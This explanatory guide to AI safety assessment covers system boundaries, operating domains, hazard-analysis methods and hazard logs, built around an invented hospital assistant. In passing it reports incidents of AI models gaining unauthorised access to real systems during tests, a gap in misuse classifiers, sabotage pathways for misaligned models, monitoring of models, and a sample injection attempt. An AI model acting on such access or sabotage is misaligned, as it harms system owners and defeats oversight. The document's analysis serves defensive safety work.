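Headings 2 and 3 of the hospital group's outline cover the system and its operating environment. A team writes them before it looks for hazards, because it can't find hazards in a place it has overlooked. It first defines the system's boundary and lists every place where the system runs. It then describes the people, inputs, permissions and oversight in each place as a set of operating conditions.

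### Where the system ends

The boundary separates the parts whose safety the author has to demonstrate from the parts the author takes as given. For the invented hospital assistant, the boundary encloses the model, its instructions, the filters, the record search, the screen on which clinicians read the drafts, and the clinicians' approval. The patient portal (the website where patients write their messages), the records system and the ambulance service are outside it. A boundary around the software alone would leave out the clinicians, who catch 90% of the missed emergencies.

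A component usually belongs inside the system boundary if a change to it would alter one of the report's figures. The underlying model therefore belongs inside, even though the hospital group can't modify it, because a new version could change the 2% miss rate. The group can record the model's version and ask for a contract that requires the provider to announce changes.

The team also needs to record everything that crosses the boundary, which way it passes, and who can alter it. Suppose the portal cuts off messages after 2,000 characters. If a patient writes at length about a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain in the last line, neither the assistant nor the clinician sees that line. Someone has to ask what the portal does to incoming messages, because the problem would not show up in the provider's tests, which feed complete messages to the model, or in a trial where clinicians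 read the shortened text.

### Every place where the system runs

Most deployed systems also run in places their users don't see. With a hospital assistant, for example, the provider's engineers keep a copy for developing updates, the hospital may have another for training new staff, contractors rate sample drafts, and testers try to make the assistant fail. The model can be identical in all of these places while the users, safeguards and records differ.

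Somebody usually pays for each use of the assistant, so bills, access credentials and contracts are better sources than a survey of department heads, who would list only the places they remember. If the portal passes on 20,000 messages in a day and the provider charges for 23,000 drafts, the team has 3,000 drafts to explain. Some may be repeats after an error, and others may come from a department that has started using the assistant on its own.

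Anthropic overlooked one place where its models were used, the human feedback platforms on which contractors converse with the models and judge their answers for use in further training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff used. It rated the risk of its models helping individuals or small groups to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating relied partly on classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the feedback platforms.

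Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many with screening that Anthropic judged inadequate. The company acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and corrected the February rating from very low to low. Coverage of the August report can confuse this correction with a separate rating change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully in high-stakes situations, from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

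Anthropic looked for damage by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is fairly good evidence against open misuse, but it depends on how well the model recognises harmful questions that are phrased innocently. Anthropic concluded that other gaps like this one had become more likely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and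 affect a great many conversations.

The February report named the models it covered and described their safeguards in detail. A reader could check that list and still miss the gap, which was in a route to the models. A table with a row for each place the models could be used, and a column for the safeguards running there, would at least have had an empty cell to fill.

Test environments belong in the same table. AI developers often test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and rely on the environment being cut off from the internet. In mid-2026 several of these environments turned out to be connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside company's misconfigured test environment left them with internet access.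 OpenAI also had failures, one of which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed its incidents only in a large review of past tests that it began because of the events at OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar-looking case in August. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The description of the environment was correct, but the model's behaviour surprised the testers.

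The claim that a system is isolated therefore needs evidence, such as the date when someone last tried to reach outside systems from within it and failed. The hospital group could check its training copy by entering a fictitious patient in the live records only. If the training copy can find that patient, it can also access real patients' records. The group should repeat the check whenever anyone changes the configuration, and ask the provider for the same evidence about the provider's test copies.

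### People, inputs, permissions and oversight

For each place on the list, the team describes who uses the system and who else its output affects. Patients write to the hospital assistant and clinicians read its drafts, but the output can also affect someone who does neither, such as a child whose mother asks about his fever from her own account. The inputs include everything that reaches the model, both the message and the parts of the patient's record that the search adds to it.

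Written instructions can be mistaken for permissions. The group could instruct the model not to open psychiatric notes, and the model would probably comply most of the time, but a block in the records system would protect the notes even when it didn't. The description should state what the connected systems technically allow and list the instructions separately as a weaker safeguard.

"A human reviews the output" is too vague a description of oversight. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that unclear descriptions of the human's role hide risks, and that companies use the mere presence of a human to shift accountability. She borrows a list of nine roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. People can be there to correct errors, to take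 over when the system breaks down, to give reasons for a decision, or to protect the dignity of those it affects. They can also be there to slow the process down, to link the system with its users, to take the blame, to show that somebody has done something, or to keep their jobs.

The clinicians who approve the hospital assistant's drafts are there to correct errors, which takes time. At one minute per draft, reading 20,000 drafts a day takes about 333 hours, or more than 40 eight-hour shifts. If the group schedules half that time, clinicians have 30 seconds per draft and could end up taking the blame for errors instead of correcting them. The description should include the time available, whether clinicians see the patient's original message beside the draft, and whether they may reject a draft without explaining why.

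### Operating conditions for cars and aircraft

Makers of automated vehicles specify a vehicle's operating conditions as its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. The conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present.

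The levels differ in what happens at the edge of the ODD. A level 3 feature prompts the driver to take over when the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. A level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a safe state without help, such as by stopping on the hard shoulder. A level 5 vehicle has no such limits and can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other road users and the vehicle's own speed. The entry below describes a hypothetical feature that drives the vehicle in motorway traffic jams.

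| Group | Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside | How the vehicle detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Motorway with a central barrier | Roadworks, tunnels, other roads | Map, position, cameras |
| Environmental | Rain | Up to 2.5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow | Rain sensor |
| Environmental | Light | Daylight | Dusk and night | Light sensor |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h | Wheel sensors |
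| Dynamic | Traffic | A vehicle within 100 metres ahead | Empty lane, people on the road | Radar, cameras |

Most of these rows have a number or a clear category, and the vehicle has a sensor for each. But individual ranges are rarely enough, because conditions interact. For example, the feature might manage 60 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in light rain, which would need another row in the table. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations among the parameters its ontology. They consider the relations much harder to write down in advance, especially when they depend on something as complicated as the weather.

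The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the ODD for aviation. Its definition resembles the one for cars but applies to any AI-based system, and also to the component that contains the machine learning. The distinction is useful because the two domains can differ. For example, an airliner may be able to land in fog by instruments, while its camera-based landing aid needs a clear view of the runway. The crew then has to know that the aid is outside its domain even though the aircraft is not. EASA also requires developers to show that the training and test data represent the conditions in the component's ODD.

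### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts normally write an ODD early in a project. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive it from records of past operation when a system is already in use or has interactions that nobody fully understands. Each record is a point with several coordinates, such as an aircraft's altitude and rate of climb.

Their method puts a bell-shaped function around each recorded point. Its value α is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

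αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Here x is the condition to be judged, xᵢ is the recorded point, k runs over the coordinates, and σᵢₖ is the width of the bell along coordinate k. The method then combines the values for all N recorded points into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points each give a condition a value of 0.6, and all others are too far away to matter, the condition's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar records, such as 10%.

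The widths of the bells also come from the data. The bells are wide enough to bridge the gaps where recorded points are close together, and much narrower around isolated points, so a single odd record adds little to the domain. The method can also take points that experts know to be outside the domain, and it shrinks the nearby bells until the score at each of those points is below a set limit.

The researchers tested this method on two preliminary versions of an AI-based system that warns pilots of collisions, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Because they knew the true operating domain, they could check the derived one against a million sample conditions for each version. More than 99% of the conditions the method placed inside the domain were in fact inside it. Accepting every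 sample would have been right only 79% of the time for the vertical version and 74% for the horizontal one.

The method also left out a large part of the true domain. With the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, the vertical version accepted about 467,000 of the 789,000 sample conditions inside the true domain (59%) and wrongly accepted fewer than 5,000 outside it. The horizontal version accepted 46% of the conditions inside. The 10% applies to conditions like those in the records, which did not cover large parts of the true domain. Wrongly excluding conditions is safer than wrongly including them, but a monitor built on this boundary would raise many false alarms.

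In a separate test, the researchers treated one region of the vertical data as forbidden. The simplest alternative, which draws an envelope around all the recorded points, wrongly accepted 55% of the test conditions in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after they entered known points from the region as exclusions.

Christensen and colleagues note that an operational design domain (ODD) derived from records shows where the records are dense, and that frequent conditions are not necessarily safe. If crews often flew in a dangerous way, the method would place that behaviour inside the ODD. The researchers drew their test conditions from the same sources as their records, so the results don't show what happens when operations change. They recommend using the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, alongside expert judgement.

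### When the environment is language

The hospital group has plenty of past messages, but the method can't use them directly because it needs coordinates. A message's length, its arrival time and the age on the patient's account are easy to measure, but none of them shows whether the patient mentions chest pain in passing, which matters far more to safety than length does.

Software can turn a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method would run on embeddings, but its results would be hard to trust. "I have chest pain" and "I no longer have chest pain" can lie close together although only one describes an emergency. The large number of dimensions is also a problem. In an artificial test with five dimensions and sparse data, Christensen and colleagues found that the derived region could change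 drastically with the width of the bells. At a fixed threshold, the derived region overlapped the true region by at most 3% with their standard setting and by up to 59% with a narrower one.

It is also harder to notice when an assistant has left its domain than when a car has. A car's rain sensor responds when the rain gets heavier. If a mother writes in English from her own account about her son's fever, the age, language and message length all look normal, and the assistant replies fluently whether or not it handles children's fevers well. Long conversations can also leave the domain gradually, without any single message clearly crossing the boundary.

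For every condition, the hospital group can record how it would find out about a breach. It can enforce some limits technically, such as by having the portal refuse accounts for under-18s. It can check others with software, as long as it measures the software's errors. A check for messages about children that wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary messages would divert about 200 a day to staff. Where neither approach is practical, the group should assume that breaches happen and treat them as part of the real environment, because a clause restricting the service to adults does not protect children who use it anyway, such as the boy with the fever.

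### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf proposes an ODD for AI systems in general that relies on categories instead of measurements. Her starting point is the definition of the ODD in a report from the US road safety agency, and she replaces its headings on roads and weather with five others:

- **Application or domain:** the field of use, such as human health, finance or law.
- **Users and agents:** everyone with a part in the system, including end users, the people whose data it contains, the workers who label its training data, and the human reviewers in their nine possible roles.
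- **Vector:** the part through which harm can arise or spread, for example training data, source code, sensors, interfaces or maintenance.
- **Protected characteristics:** features such as age, disability, language and race, because failures of AI often fall hardest on particular groups.
- **Assets:** what the organisation has to protect, including data, money, equipment and staff.

The team then considers how entries from the five categories combine and writes each hazard it finds as a row. Khlaaf's completed example covers an image classifier for detecting skin cancer.

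| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | System design, model training |
| Hazard | The training data does not represent some groups properly |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier mistakes a cancer for something benign, or misses it |
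| Risk index | 2B (critical severity, probable) |

Khlaaf leaves the fields for countermeasures and remaining risk empty in this example, and she treats estimating likelihood as outside the scope of her paper.

The categories help a team think of problems it might otherwise miss. For the hospital assistant, "language" is a protected characteristic and a reviewer who corrects errors is one of the agents. A team that considers the two together will ask who approves the Spanish drafts. A clinician who reads no Spanish can't spot an emergency in a Spanish message, so the 90% catch rate would not hold for patients who write in Spanish. Neither the provider's tests nor a general statement about human approval would reveal this problem.

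Khlaaf's list of agents also includes the people who label data and help to fine-tune models, so a team at Anthropic working through it in February would have considered the human feedback platforms. The team might still have missed the problem, because the only labeller in Khlaaf's examples is someone harmed by toxic material, while Anthropic needed to consider contractors as possible sources of misuse.

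Khlaaf's procedure has two weaknesses. The first is the number of combinations to review. Even with the application fixed, her sample subcategories allow more than 30,000, which would take a team over 500 hours at a minute each. In practice the team has to choose, and the dangerous combinations are the ones nobody thinks to choose. The second weakness is that a finished row doesn't include the limits within which the system works well enough. The skin cancer row links a hazard to race and training data, but it doesn't specify the skin tones on which the classifier works well enough, or how a doctor would know that a patient falls outside them. The driving example includes both. A team using Khlaaf's categories should add two columns to her table, one for the limit and one for how to detect a breach.

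### The objection that a general-purpose model has no domain

The same language model can draft letters to patients, write software and help with a tax return. A critic could reasonably say that such a model has no bounded operating environment to describe, or that it resembles a level 5 vehicle, which by definition has no limits on its operating environment.

Khlaaf accepts that nobody can assess a model for every conceivable task, and attributes this to the lack of a defined domain. She proposes assessing each intended application separately. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. She adds that the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different applications. For example, a made-up fact is harmless in a short story but could kill someone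 in a reply about the dose of a blood thinner.

This answer works well for the hospital group. The group has one application, so it does not need to know how well the model performs unrelated tasks, such as writing tax advice. It also knows its patients and can switch the assistant off when the conditions no longer hold.

Defining an operating domain works less well for the developer of a public chatbot, because users choose the applications. An aircraft manufacturer knows what kind of aircraft it is building, and the authorities can stop an airline from using a small passenger plane to fight fires. Chatbot users can ask medical questions without anyone's permission. The developer could study actual use and assess the most common applications, but rare uses can be the most harmful. Defining the domain as "general assistance" would hardly narrow it.

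The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are also difficult to fit under any application. Contractors were rating answers and testers were measuring hacking skills when the safeguards or the isolation failed. Neither activity is a product that somebody would have submitted for assessment. Anthropic could have assessed every intended application and still missed both problems.

Khlaaf's comparison with aviation suggests a partial solution that her paper does not develop. Authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, and an engine's manufacturer has to supply installation instructions that state its operating limits. The aircraft manufacturer then shows that its design keeps the engine within those limits. Similarly, an AI developer could assess a model everywhere the developer itself runs it, cover the risks that are present in every deployment, and publish the conditions in which its test results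 hold. Deployers would then assess their own applications. The comparison is imperfect because an engine has measurable limits for temperature and speed, while a developer may not know where a language model begins to fail. Still, a deployer could use even a modest statement, such as "tested in English and Spanish on messages of up to 500 words".

### The environment table for the hospital assistant

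The hospital group's table uses the columns of a driving ODD and adds the places and people missing from it. All entries are invented.

| Item | Inside the operating domain | Outside | How the group enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places of use | Live service on the patient portal; training copy with fictitious patients | Other departments, private use by staff | Monthly comparison of the portal's counts with the provider's bill |
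| Patients | Adults | Children, including those whose parents write for them | Portal refuses accounts for under-18s; clinicians mark messages about children |
| Language | English and Spanish | All others, and messages that mix in a third language | Language check with a measured error rate |
| Inputs | Complete text of the message | Photographs, attachments, shortened text | Portal diverts attachments to staff; a daily test message of maximum length |
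| Volume | About 20,000 messages a day, of which 100 describe an emergency | Surges, for instance during an outbreak | Hourly count; clinicians review a random sample for emergencies |
| Connected systems | Portal; record of the patient who is writing | Other patients' records, the internet | Records system refuses; test with a fictitious patient |
| Permissions | Writing a draft | Sending it, changing records, booking appointments | Assistant's account has no rights to do so |
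| Human oversight | A clinician who reads the patient's language sees the original message and approves each draft | Bulk approval, approval of an unopened message | Log of reading times; rota by language |
| Versions | Listed versions of model, instructions and filters | Any other version | Contract requires notice; automatic check each morning |
| Provider's staff and contractors | Named support staff, for faults the group has reported | Rating drafts or training models on patients' messages | Contract; quarterly review of access logs |
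| Test copies, at the group and the provider | No connection to live systems | Any route to real patients or records | Attempt to connect after every change, with date and result |

Each row should also record who last confirmed it and when. The provider can fill in the versions and its own staff's access. Later in the report, the group will turn some of the entries into formal limits on its conclusions.

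Some of these checks are much stronger than others. The assistant has no technical means of sending a message, so the permissions row stays accurate unless someone changes the account. The group relies on busy clinicians to notice and mark messages about children, and it can find out how many they miss only by having someone read a sample of past messages in full. Until then, the group should record the number as unknown in that cell.

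## Finding the hazards and recording them

The hospital group can use the environment table to decide where to look for hazards, and some rows, such as the one on children, already point to a hazard. Safety engineers find the rest with methods that differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a published list, a step in the work, a broken part, a decision, an attacker or a past accident. The team records each hazard in the hazard log, a running table of hazards with their causes, consequences, safeguards and owners.

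### Lists of known hazards

The easiest method is to take an existing list of hazards and check whether each one could occur in the system being assessed. EU law has long included such a list for machinery. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) compiles one for AI from the research literature. It sorts hazards by the stage of the system's life at which they arise, the kind of remedy they need, and whether the developers can deal with them alone. For example, overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones, is a technical hazard that developers can measure. A poor choice of model is a procedural hazard, and one remedy is to require developers to record their reasons for the choice.

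A list helps a team find problems outside its own experience, but it contains nothing about the hospital. Khlaaf objects that catalogues of AI harms don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is or what would follow. Schnitzer and colleagues' list covers mainly neural networks because they built it around a single industrial application.

Their definition of a hazard is narrow too. They count only the underlying causes of a system's failure to work as its makers intended, whereas Khlaaf insists that safety work must also cover harm from a system that works as intended. Suppose the hospital assistant answers so promptly that patients start writing to the portal when they should call an ambulance. Even if every draft correctly advised them to call one, they would have lost the time a clinician took to approve it. A team that looked only for malfunctions would miss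 this hazard.

### Guided what-if analysis

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry of the 1960s. The team divides a process into steps and writes down what should happen at each one. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "late", to imagine how each step could deviate. For each deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards. In a chemical plant, applying "no" to "flow" gives "no flow", which a blocked pipe might cause. The table shows five guide words applied to the hospital step in which the portal passes a patient's message to the assistant.

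| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The message never arrives | A patient with an emergency waits for a reply |
| Part of | The portal cuts off the end | The assistant doesn't see the mention of chest pain |
| As well as | The message includes an old email that the patient pasted in | The assistant answers last month's question |
| Other than | The message is about the patient's child | The child gets advice meant for an adult |
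| Late | The message arrives hours later, after an outage | The advice is correct but comes too late |

HAZOP is good at finding problems in the handover between steps, which nobody may feel responsible for. However, it is slow. Twelve steps and seven guide words make 84 discussions, which take 14 hours at ten minutes each. The team also considers deviations one at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. The guide words help less with language than with chemistry, because the pressure in a pipe can only be too high or too low, while the guide word "other than", applied to a draft, covers every wrong sentence the assistant could write.

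### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's components and asks how each could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Engineers have used the method since the 1940s (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). At the hospital, the team would find that if the record search fails, the assistant might write a fluent draft without knowing about the patient's heart condition.

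Khlaaf argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software faults are systematic, which means they have a definite cause, such as a design error, and persist until someone fixes it. Measuring how often they occur doesn't identify that cause. Machine learning adds a difficulty because designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. FMEA also examines one component at a time, so it misses harm that arises when every component works. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects if it is part of an analysis of the whole system.

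Suppose that ten of the hospital's 100 daily emergencies are mentioned only in the last line of a message, and that the two that the assistant misses each day are among those ten. The portal then adds a closing question, "Is there anything else?", and late mentions double to 20 a day. If the assistant still misses one in five of them, it now misses four emergencies a day. Its miss rate has risen from 2% to almost 4%, although nobody has changed its software.

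Adding a second copy of the assistant also reduces risk less than adding a backup pump does. If a pump fails 2% of the time and an engineer installs a second one that fails independently, both will be out of order only 0.04% of the time. A second copy of the assistant would miss much the same messages as the first, so the miss rate would stay close to 2%. A report that treated the two copies as independent could understate the risk fiftyfold.

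But Khlaaf goes too far in calling it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. The fault may be systematic, but the messages that trigger it arrive more or less at random, so testing a representative sample gives a usable failure rate for as long as the mix of messages stays the same. Language models also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same message can produce nine good drafts and one bad one. A team can also ask how the record search might fail without knowing how often it does. Khlaaf's own template needs such rates too, because its risk index requires a likelihood for each hazard. Her point that working components can cause harm is harder to answer, and it is the reason to use another method alongside FMEA.

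### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when a person, program or organisation fails to keep a process within safe limits, which can occur even if nothing is broken.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The hospital group wants to avoid deaths and injuries among patients. The hazardous state is that a patient with an emergency receives a reply that treats it as routine.
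2. **Control diagram.** The team draws who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. A clinician controls the reply by approving, editing or rejecting the draft, and sees the patient's message and the draft. A manager controls the clinician's workload, and sees the length of the queue and the number of approvals.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team asks whether harm could follow if someone takes it, fails to take it, or takes it at the wrong time. One answer is that the clinician approves a draft without reading it when the message describes an emergency.
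4. **Loss scenarios.** The team works out how this could come about.

A possible explanation is that clinicians rarely see a missed emergency. The assistant misses two in 20,000 drafts, or one in 10,000. A clinician who spends a minute on each draft reads 480 in an eight-hour shift, and so comes across a missed emergency about once in 21 shifts. The other drafts may need small changes, but overall the clinician comes to see careful reading as a waste of time. Patients who go to an emergency department after a bad reply don't write back to the clinician who approved it, while the manager sees the queue getting shorter.

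A check of the components would find nothing wrong. The model misses 2% of emergencies, as expected, clinicians caught 90% of the misses in the trial, and the system has recorded an approval for every draft. But suppose clinicians now approve a quarter of the drafts unread and still catch 90% of the misses in the rest. Of the two misses a day, 0.5 go out unread and 0.15 are read but not caught. That makes 0.65 a day, or 237 a year, more than three times the original 73. A better model could make the problem worse, because clinicians would see fewer errors and have less reason to read the drafts. The remedy is to supply the missing feedback, for instance by planting test drafts with the emergency advice removed and telling clinicians whether they caught them.

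Rismani and colleagues examined how well STPA transfers to AI by applying it to three cases: a Dutch program for warning doctors about blood infections in premature babies, Canadian software for adjusting diabetic patients' insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author consulted developers and researchers on the two medical systems, and held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop on the image generators. The team then drew three control diagrams for each case.

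Several of the hazards they found lay between teams or between people and software. Model developers often relied on datasets that another team had compiled, and had no way to report problems back. Hospital policy determined whether doctors had to act on the infection warning, in which case the program controlled them, or could treat it as information they were free to ignore. The group could ask whether its own clinicians are free to overrule the assistant, since a tight target for approvals would in effect let the assistant decide.

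Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA needs only a few adaptations for AI, and wrote PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft. The study shows that STPA can be used on very different AI systems, but provides no evidence that it finds more hazards than FMEA or a good list, because the researchers did not apply any other method to the same three cases. They acknowledge that STPA takes time and expertise, that the result depends on the analysts' values, and that a diagram of control and feedback is a poor fit for people who make decisions together. None of the cases involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own.

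### Deliberate misuse

Some people will try to make the system do harm. In threat modelling, a method from computer security, the team lists what an attacker might want, who that attacker could be, where they could reach the system and what defences are in place. At the hospital, anyone with a patient account can reach the assistant through the message box. A patient could paste in an instruction to quote another patient's record, but the records system would block it. A patient could also claim to have lost a prescription for strong painkillers, in words chosen to make the assistant promise a new one, and the clinician would be the only safeguard against that.

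Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Threat modelling alone would therefore miss the hazard in the case of the mother who writes in good faith about her son's fever. The distinction is less clear for language models, because someone can use a chatbot to harm a third person without attacking the chatbot. Khlaaf's framework can still cover such cases, since it allows a threat to count as a type of hazard.

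She also criticises the way AI developers use the term "red teaming". In security, it means a staged attack to find out whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers mostly use it for attempts to get harmful output from a model, which she considers closer to stress testing. If the provider says it has red-teamed the assistant, the hospital group should not assume its own staff would notice an attack.

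### Searching past incidents

Past incidents show what can go wrong. The team searches for cases involving similar systems, discards those that could not happen here, and asks which of the team's own safeguards would have prevented the harm in each remaining case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 649 incidents in March 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and distinguishes incidents from hazards. The monitor's summaries need checking against the original articles. For example, the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is labelled as AI-generated.

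These collections depend on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. If a patient has a heart attack after a reply that left out a line of advice, the family may never connect the two events or contact a journalist. Finding no similar cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates part of the search. The researchers collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face and found that only 14% had a section on risks. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of another card's, which left 2,672 distinct ones. The tool searches these cards and the incident database for the closest matches to a new model's description. A language model then rewrites their risks as short phrases and links them to likely uses and remedies. The tool ranks risks higher if they affect many uses or have already caused real harm.

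Rao and colleagues tested the tool on popular models whose developers had documented the risks. Using ten similar model cards, it recovered 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The researchers attribute the low match rate partly to gaps in the cards, and they did find relevant additions when they read the results for ten models. The 75% recovery rate doesn't measure how well the tool finds risks that developers don't already know about.

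Rao and colleagues then tested the reports with 50 developers. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk sections of another model's card, and had to ask their manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG 4.46 and the cards 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks. For clear remedies, they rated RiskRAG 4.08 and the cards 3.08. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG. It did not score significantly higher for being easy to understand or for relevance to the task, although one of its main aims was to relate risks to particular uses.

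In a larger study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models, once with each kind of report. Three of the paper's authors scored the participants' written reasons. Developers and designers gave significantly better reasons with RiskRAG, but media professionals did not. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading either kind of report. Rao and colleagues interpret a larger drop with RiskRAG as a sign of more careful thinking, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant in any group.

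The hospital group could use such a tool to prepare for a first meeting. None of the studies compared it with a trained team or checked whether its users prevented more harm.

### The hazard log

The log needs one row per hazard. The hospital group's first row is below, with its columns listed vertically to fit the page. All entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | H-001, open |
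| Hazard | The draft omits advice to seek emergency care although the message describes an emergency |
| Where it applies | Live service, adults, English and Spanish |
| Found through | HAZOP, "part of" |
| Causes | (a) Patient mentions the emergency only in the last line; (b) portal cuts off the message; (c) patient describes the symptoms indirectly |
| Consequences | Patient seeks help too late; possible death or permanent injury |
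| How often | 2 of the 100 emergencies a day |
| Safeguard in place | Clinician approves every draft and catches 90% of the omissions |
| What remains | 0.2 a day, or 73 a year |
| Grade | To be added |
| Further measures | For (a), a separate check of the end of each message; for (b), a daily test message of maximum length; for (c), more such messages in the test set |
| Hazards the measures could add | False alarms that take up clinicians' time |
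| Evidence | Test of the current model version; trial of the approval step |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer, by name |
| Linked rows | H-002, clinician approves a draft without reading it |
| Last review | Date and reason |

Causes, hazards and consequences are easy to mix up. Here the overlooked last line is a cause, the missing advice is the hazard, and the late treatment is a consequence. The distinction matters because most safeguards address only one cause. For example, checking the end of each message doesn't help if a portal has already cut the end off. If the group had written only "AI error" in the hazard field, nobody would know what to fix.

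Khlaaf's template has no fields for an owner, evidence or a review date, and a log without these soon goes out of date. The group should also record the hazards it rejects and why. Otherwise the next team will discuss them again, or won't notice when a reason for rejecting one no longer applies.

### Arguing that the list is complete enough

At some point the team has to stop looking for hazards and justify that decision in the report. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, and claims that the risk from misalignment outside those eight is also low. The main support for this claim is that Anthropic thought carefully about how such harm could happen and could think of no other pathways. Critics can reply that this shows only that Anthropic tried hard to think of others.

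That criticism is fair. Effort is good evidence only if people who make the effort usually succeed, and Anthropic's February report overlooked the contractor platforms. Anthropic's list of pathways has also grown since April, when *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, named six and included a separate heading for others. Some of the growth may come from a wider scope or a finer division, but it is still a reason to expect a ninth pathway.

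However, most of the documents that AI developers publish don't address unlisted risks at all, so readers have no claim to dispute. The August report also contains a better argument than the one from effort. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be able to plan or carry out harmful actions without its monitoring detecting signs of them. If so, the monitoring would also detect harm by a pathway that nobody had listed, provided the pathway ran through a place that Anthropic monitors.

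The hospital group can support its claim by making the top level of its list complete by construction, because a patient's message must receive a correct reply, a wrong reply, a late reply or none at all. This stops the team from forgetting a whole class of outcomes, though it guarantees little about the details. The group can also report how many new hazards each session produced. A sequence such as 14, 6, 2, 0 is some reason to stop, unless the same people attended all four sessions and were getting tired.

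Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so both teams have missed 4.

total ≈ 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 hazards, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. Two teams of clinicians will miss many of the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. A clinician and a software engineer would be a better pairing.

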